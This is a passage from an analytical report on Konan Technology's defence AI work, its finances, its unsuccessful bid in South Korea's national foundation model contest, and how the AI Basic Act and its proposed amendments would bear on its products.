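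The other part of Konan's defence business is AI for unmanned equipment. Konan is preparing a self-flying drone with a partner for the first half of 2027, and is developing an AI pilot with its shareholder Korea Aerospace Industries. Yang said such equipment must keep working when communications fail, so the AI has to process data and make judgements on board. Nobody can approve a drone's decisions while its link is down, whereas an analyst can reject a draft from ARGO-X. Kim Dong-won's article includes no statement from Konan about which decisions it would reserve for people in that situation.

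### Revenue and losses

Lee (2026) reported in *코난테크, 2분기 매출 42억…영업손실 37% 축소* that Konan had record revenue in 2025. Even so, its operating loss (the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue) had reached almost 10 billion won by the end of September 2025, most of it from a weak first half. The table gives figures in billions of won.

| Period | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, 2026 | Operating loss, 2025 | Operating loss, 2026 |
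|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 7.46 | 8.05 | 8.44 | 6.81 |
| Third quarter | 16.46 | 7.90 | 1.55 | 2.30 |
| First nine months | 23.92 | 15.95 | 9.99 | 9.11 |

In August, Konan reported that second-quarter revenue had risen 23% to 4.17 billion won and its operating loss had shrunk 37% to 2.82 billion. Kim said he would speed up growth in the second half of the year, but third-quarter revenue fell 52% from a year earlier. Konan blamed the timing of public and defence orders, installation work and revenue booking. That explanation is plausible because Konan depends on projects and its revenue is uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, it brought in more than twice as much as in the previous six months combined.

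The lost revenue can't have been very profitable. Revenue fell by 8.6 billion won in the third quarter, but the operating loss grew by only about 0.75 billion, so costs must have fallen by nearly 8 billion. Much of the 2025 revenue may have gone straight to hardware suppliers or project partners.

LLM work brought in 8.61 billion won in the first nine months of 2026, or 54% of revenue. Konan Search, which accounted for just over half of sales in 2021, brought in 4.01 billion, or 25%. Video and image analysis fell to about 0.98 billion from 2.13 billion a year earlier. LLM and search income may be hard to separate, however, because an LLM project usually includes a search engine.

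These figures show that customers pay for Konan LLM, but not whether it makes a profit, because the published results don't divide costs by product. Konan's gross profit for the first half of 2026, which is what remained after the direct costs of delivering its work, isn't promising. It was 0.5 billion won on revenue of 8.05 billion, leaving about 6 won in every 100 to pay for research, sales and management. That was still better than the first half of 2025, when delivery cost more than customers paid.

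At the end of September Konan had 18.89 billion won of signed work not yet booked as revenue, 16% less than a year before. In August the company reported a backlog of 22.5 billion won for the end of June, but the November results give 18.29 billion for the same date. Lee's articles don't explain the discrepancy. The backlog shrank by about a sixth over the summer if the August figure is right, or grew slightly if the November one is.

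In its November filing, Konan said it would improve its finances by turning its work into products and reusing software. Building a new system for each ministry or factory takes a lot of skilled labour, and the contracts for Seoyon E-Hwa and the legislation ministry are each worth less than 1.5 billion won. If Agent-X lets Konan install agents it has already built, each new contract should cost less to deliver.

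## What have its leaders said about state support and AI regulation?

Kim Young-sum wants the state to give Korean AI companies resources they can't easily get themselves. He asked for chips to train a national language model in 2025 and for military data in 2026. Konan's leaders have said much less about regulation. Kim doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, which took effect on 22 January 2026.

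### Kim's bid for a national model

Kim's clearest political position is his support for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds and controls itself. On 28 July 2025, while Konan was competing for state support, he told Financial News that Konan had worked for 26 years to make Korea more independent in AI. He said that if the government chose Konan, the company would help make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

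The competition was the science ministry's Independent AI Foundation Model Project. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. The ministry wanted a Korean one with at least 95% of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months. The budget was 213.6 billion won, according to Bizhankook's *'200 Billion Won at Stake'*. The ministry planned to make the results open source, so that start-ups, smaller companies and universities could build on them.

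Fifteen teams applied, and on 25 July the ministry cut them to ten after reading their plans. The ten gave presentations on 30 and 31 July. Technical ability and experience counted for 40 points, goals and strategy for 30, and wider benefits for 30.

Konan led a team of three smaller AI companies (Synapsoft, Alchera and Pebblous) and four universities (Korea University, Yonsei, POSTECH and KAIST). It proposed AI for factories in industrial complexes, an AI platform for schools, and exports of sovereign AI to South-East Asia. Kim argued that only Konan had both kept improving its models and sold them widely.

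Konan also pointed out that the professors on its team had published more than 210 papers at leading AI conferences in five years. That can't have set the team apart much, because each of its four universities was also on at least one winning team. KAIST was on four of the five winning teams and led a bid of its own.

### A thousand more chips

Kim was confident that Konan could build a national-level model with 1,000 more GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Konan had experience with a cluster of about 140 Nvidia H100s. His figure was close to the ministry's first-year offer of 512 newer B200s or 1,024 H100s, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*.

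A rough calculation suggests that 1,000 was a reasonable minimum. NC AI, a rival bidder, proposed a model package with 200B parameters. Training a single model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take about

6 × 200 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That would take about four months on 1,140 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, and nearly three years on 140. The ministry planned its first review for December, four months after choosing the teams, so with 1,140 Konan could have finished one large training run in time. But it would have had no computing power left for the trial runs that developers need, and the finished model might still have been poor.

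Kim's route to independence also depended on Nvidia, the American company that makes the H100. Konan had taken a step towards reducing this dependence by combining its LLM server with a processor from Rebellions, a Korean chip company. But Rebellions joined SK Telecom's team in the contest.

### The result

On 4 August 2025 the ministry chose teams led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Konan lost, along with KAIST, Motif Technologies and two much larger companies, Kakao and KT, as Choi Min-ji (2025) reported in *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development*.

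The ministry promised feedback to the losing teams but gave no public reason for rejecting Konan. The Korea Times reported in August 2025 that the ministry liked the winners' plans to build models from scratch, let other companies use them commercially, and extend them from text to images and sound.

Konan's record on the first of these was mixed. It had trained its 2023 models from scratch, but by 21 July it had published a small model based on Alibaba's Qwen3. It also had to correct that model's test scores by 31 July, the second day of presentations. There is no evidence that either episode influenced the judges.

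Kim's account also leaves it unclear whether Konan built ENT-11, its main model that year, from scratch. He said Konan had used 140 H100s to develop four models, including ENT-11, "in just two months". Konan released its models over a much longer period, so he may have meant ENT-11 alone. In two months, that many chips could train a 32B model on about 1.5 trillion tokens. That is enough to build one from scratch, but only about 4% of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. ENT-11's reported results against DeepSeek would be impressive for a model trained on so little text, and would be easier to explain if Konan had started from someone else's base model.

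Konan was also competing against its second-largest shareholder, SK Telecom, and Yang Seung-hyun may still have been chief technology officer of both companies that July. No coverage of the contest suggests that this affected either bid.

Companies that lost in 2025 could still join the contest later. The ministry had planned to keep four teams after the first review, but in January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. The Investor reported that the review assessed the models' originality as well as their technical sophistication. The ministry then held a second-chance round and added a team led by Motif on 20 February, according to MLex's *South Korea picks new team to join sovereign AI development contest* (2026). Motif had lost alongside Konan six months earlier. It isn't clear whether Konan applied for the extra place.

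Motif lasted until August, when the ministry dropped it and kept Upstage, SK Telecom and LG. The three were to receive 1,000 B200s, according to Asia Business Daily's August 2026 report. By then the ministry was reconsidering the structure of the contest because the world's leading models were changing so quickly, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Konan would have faced the same problem. A target of 95% of the newest models rises as those models improve, so a number of chips that looked sufficient in July 2025 might not have been enough a year later.

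Kim doesn't seem to have commented publicly on losing. A ministry official, Jang Ki-chul, said the unsuccessful teams would get other projects, perhaps for specialised models. Konan has since won support from the defence ministry's AX Sprint scheme, which helps companies bring AI products to market quickly.

### From chips to data

According to Kim Dong-won's report, Kim said at Konan's defence summit on 13 November 2026 that three American defence companies, Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, had grown with the help of data from the Pentagon and the armed services, and that Korean companies needed the same help. He said sovereign AI faced the same problem. He also called for steady investment and field testing, because defence AI takes a long time to produce results.

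He has a point about the data, since a model can't learn to read radar signals or reconnaissance images from news articles. But those American companies also had large contracts and a lot of private capital, so data alone is unlikely to produce a Korean Palantir. An army also has good reasons not to give secret material to a contractor.

Choi Jeong-ju, now Konan's chief technology officer, had described a partial solution a year earlier. He told KoreaTechDesk that for one military project Konan had offered a model and software for training it further inside the customer's own network. He compared this to teaching someone to fish. The secret data would stay on that network, but Konan's engineers would still find it hard to correct the model's mistakes on data they weren't allowed to see.

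Yang's view that the best AI models differ little in practice weakens one argument for a national model. If the tenth-best model is almost as good as the best, a country doesn't need its own for the sake of quality. It may still want control, but anyone can download a foreign model and run it on their own machines, as Konan does with Qwen3, and the foreign developer can't switch it off. A stronger argument for a national model is that a country able to train its own models knows what went into them and can make the next one if foreign developers stop publishing theirs. In the September 2026 keynote that Lee reported, Yang didn't apply his argument to the national contest.

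Choi has also talked about exporting sovereign AI. He wants Konan to develop models with universities and research institutes in South-East Asia, where he sees strong interest but too little data and capital. The joint development matters because a country that bought a finished Korean model would only be changing its foreign supplier.

### Safety, but not the law

Konan's leaders do talk about making AI reliable. Kim said at the November summit that the company's principle was technology people can trust, which stays secure and keeps working when communications fail. Yang warned in September that AI can solve a complex problem and then fail at an unexpected task, a pattern known as the "jagged frontier". To address this, he proposed the checkpoints and human approval that he recommends to customers.

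These statements are about how to build and sell products. The accounts of those speeches and of Choi's 2025 interview don't mention the AI Basic Act, so there is no basis for saying that Konan supports or opposes it.

### How the Act applies to Konan

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions. Three of the duties it imposes could matter to an LLM developer. The account here of how they apply to Konan's products is this report's analysis, not the company's stated view.

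Article 31, on transparency, requires a company that offers a service based on generative AI to tell users in advance and label what the AI produces. If a ministry used Konan LLM for a public chatbot, people would have to be told that they were dealing with AI. The duty is harder to apply to a document that an agent drafts and an employee rewrites. Companies are struggling with such questions. Jo Byeo-ri (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported that 212 of the 461 online enquiries to the ministry's help desk by September concerned transparency.

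The second set of duties applies to high-impact AI, the Act's category for systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The fields listed in the Act include energy supply, health care, hiring, loan decisions and some decisions by public bodies. A company with a high-impact system must manage its risks, explain its results as far as is technically possible, assign people to supervise it and keep records.

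The third set applies to models trained with an extremely large amount of computation. The ministry's 2025 draft of the detailed rules set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Training Konan's 13.1B model took about 1/2,600 of that. ENT-11 would have taken about 1/14 even if Konan had trained it on as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3. For regulation, how customers use Konan's models therefore matters far more than the models' size.

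Several of those customers work in sensitive fields, but the size of the risk also matters. Korea Western Power, an energy supplier, uses its Wipibot to write up meetings, where little can go wrong, and to help staff assess the danger of a job, where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The same question of risk applies to the medical platform Konan developed with Hallym University Medical Center and to the Supreme Court's assistant for judges.

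The ministry planned to wait at least a year after the Act took effect before imposing fines. Under that plan, neither Konan nor its customers would face one before late January 2027.

### Who is responsible?

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, argued at a seminar on 16 November 2026 that companies often can't tell whether the Act covers them. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, gives her example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans. The bank could say that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who don't know about it can't challenge its assessment. Kang wanted clearer wording to rule out this reading, which she didn't say was correct.

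Konan's position is simpler than the bank's because it supplies AI to others. Customers such as Western Power, which sells electricity and uses Wipibot internally, could try the bank's argument. That could leave the duties with Konan, which knows how the model works but much less about how its customers' staff use the answers.

Kang also pointed out that leaving the final decision to a person doesn't settle whether a system is high-impact. If an employee relies on an AI's score when choosing between job applicants, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the choice. The same reasoning would apply to the Supreme Court, whose officials stress that people make the final decision. A judge who reads an AI's analysis of the disputed points before the case file may already be influenced by that analysis when reading the file.

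Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said the law should deal with how the developer and the operator share responsibility when a model works properly at delivery but becomes faulty after further training or an update. Konan could easily face this kind of dispute because it offers custom training and, in defence, tools that let customers do the training themselves.

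Jung also thought that checking only an agent's finished work may catch damage too late, while approving every step would save little time. He suggested deciding in advance which actions an agent needs approval to take. This is stricter than the final approval in Yang's plan for team-level agents, although Yang's checkpoints could serve the same purpose if some of them required a person's approval. Jung warned against adding rules just because someone expects a problem, and wanted the government to assess their costs and effects first.

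### Changing the Act

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (Ahn Se-jun, 2026) describes them. The last column of the table is an assessment of where the changes would affect Konan.

| Lead sponsor | Proposed change | Where it would affect Konan |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun | Companies must set an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of linking it to outside systems | Agent-X |
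| Chae Hyun-il | Public bodies must review security before using AI, control its access and prevent data leaks | Most of its named LLM customers |
| Lee Hoon-gi | Developers may train AI on data that isn't personal | Training text for Konan LLM |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Developers add machine-readable labels, and service providers add visible ones | Anything its models generate |
| Jeon Jong-deok | AI that strongly affects job placement, task allocation or personnel management becomes high-impact | Factory agents, if they assign work to people |

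Chae's bill could cost Konan money, but it could also help the company. On-premise software with access checks already comes close to what the bill would require, while an online service might need more changes.

The ministry has been preparing its own revision. In March it set up a study group of 50 people from academia, industry and civil society, and in September a smaller group began turning the ideas into legal text. Lee (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that the ministry was aiming for changes in the fourth quarter. The drafters may offer two versions of an article where opinions are sharply divided.

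Konan's defence products are a separate case because the Act excludes defence and national security. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided to seek a separate law for those two fields, according to Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). In other fields, the committee wants ministries to amend existing laws before writing new ones. For now, the Act's duties on high-impact AI do not apply to ARGO-X in military use or to the AI pilot that Konan is developing for unmanned aircraft, though they do apply to a system that helps a hospital.
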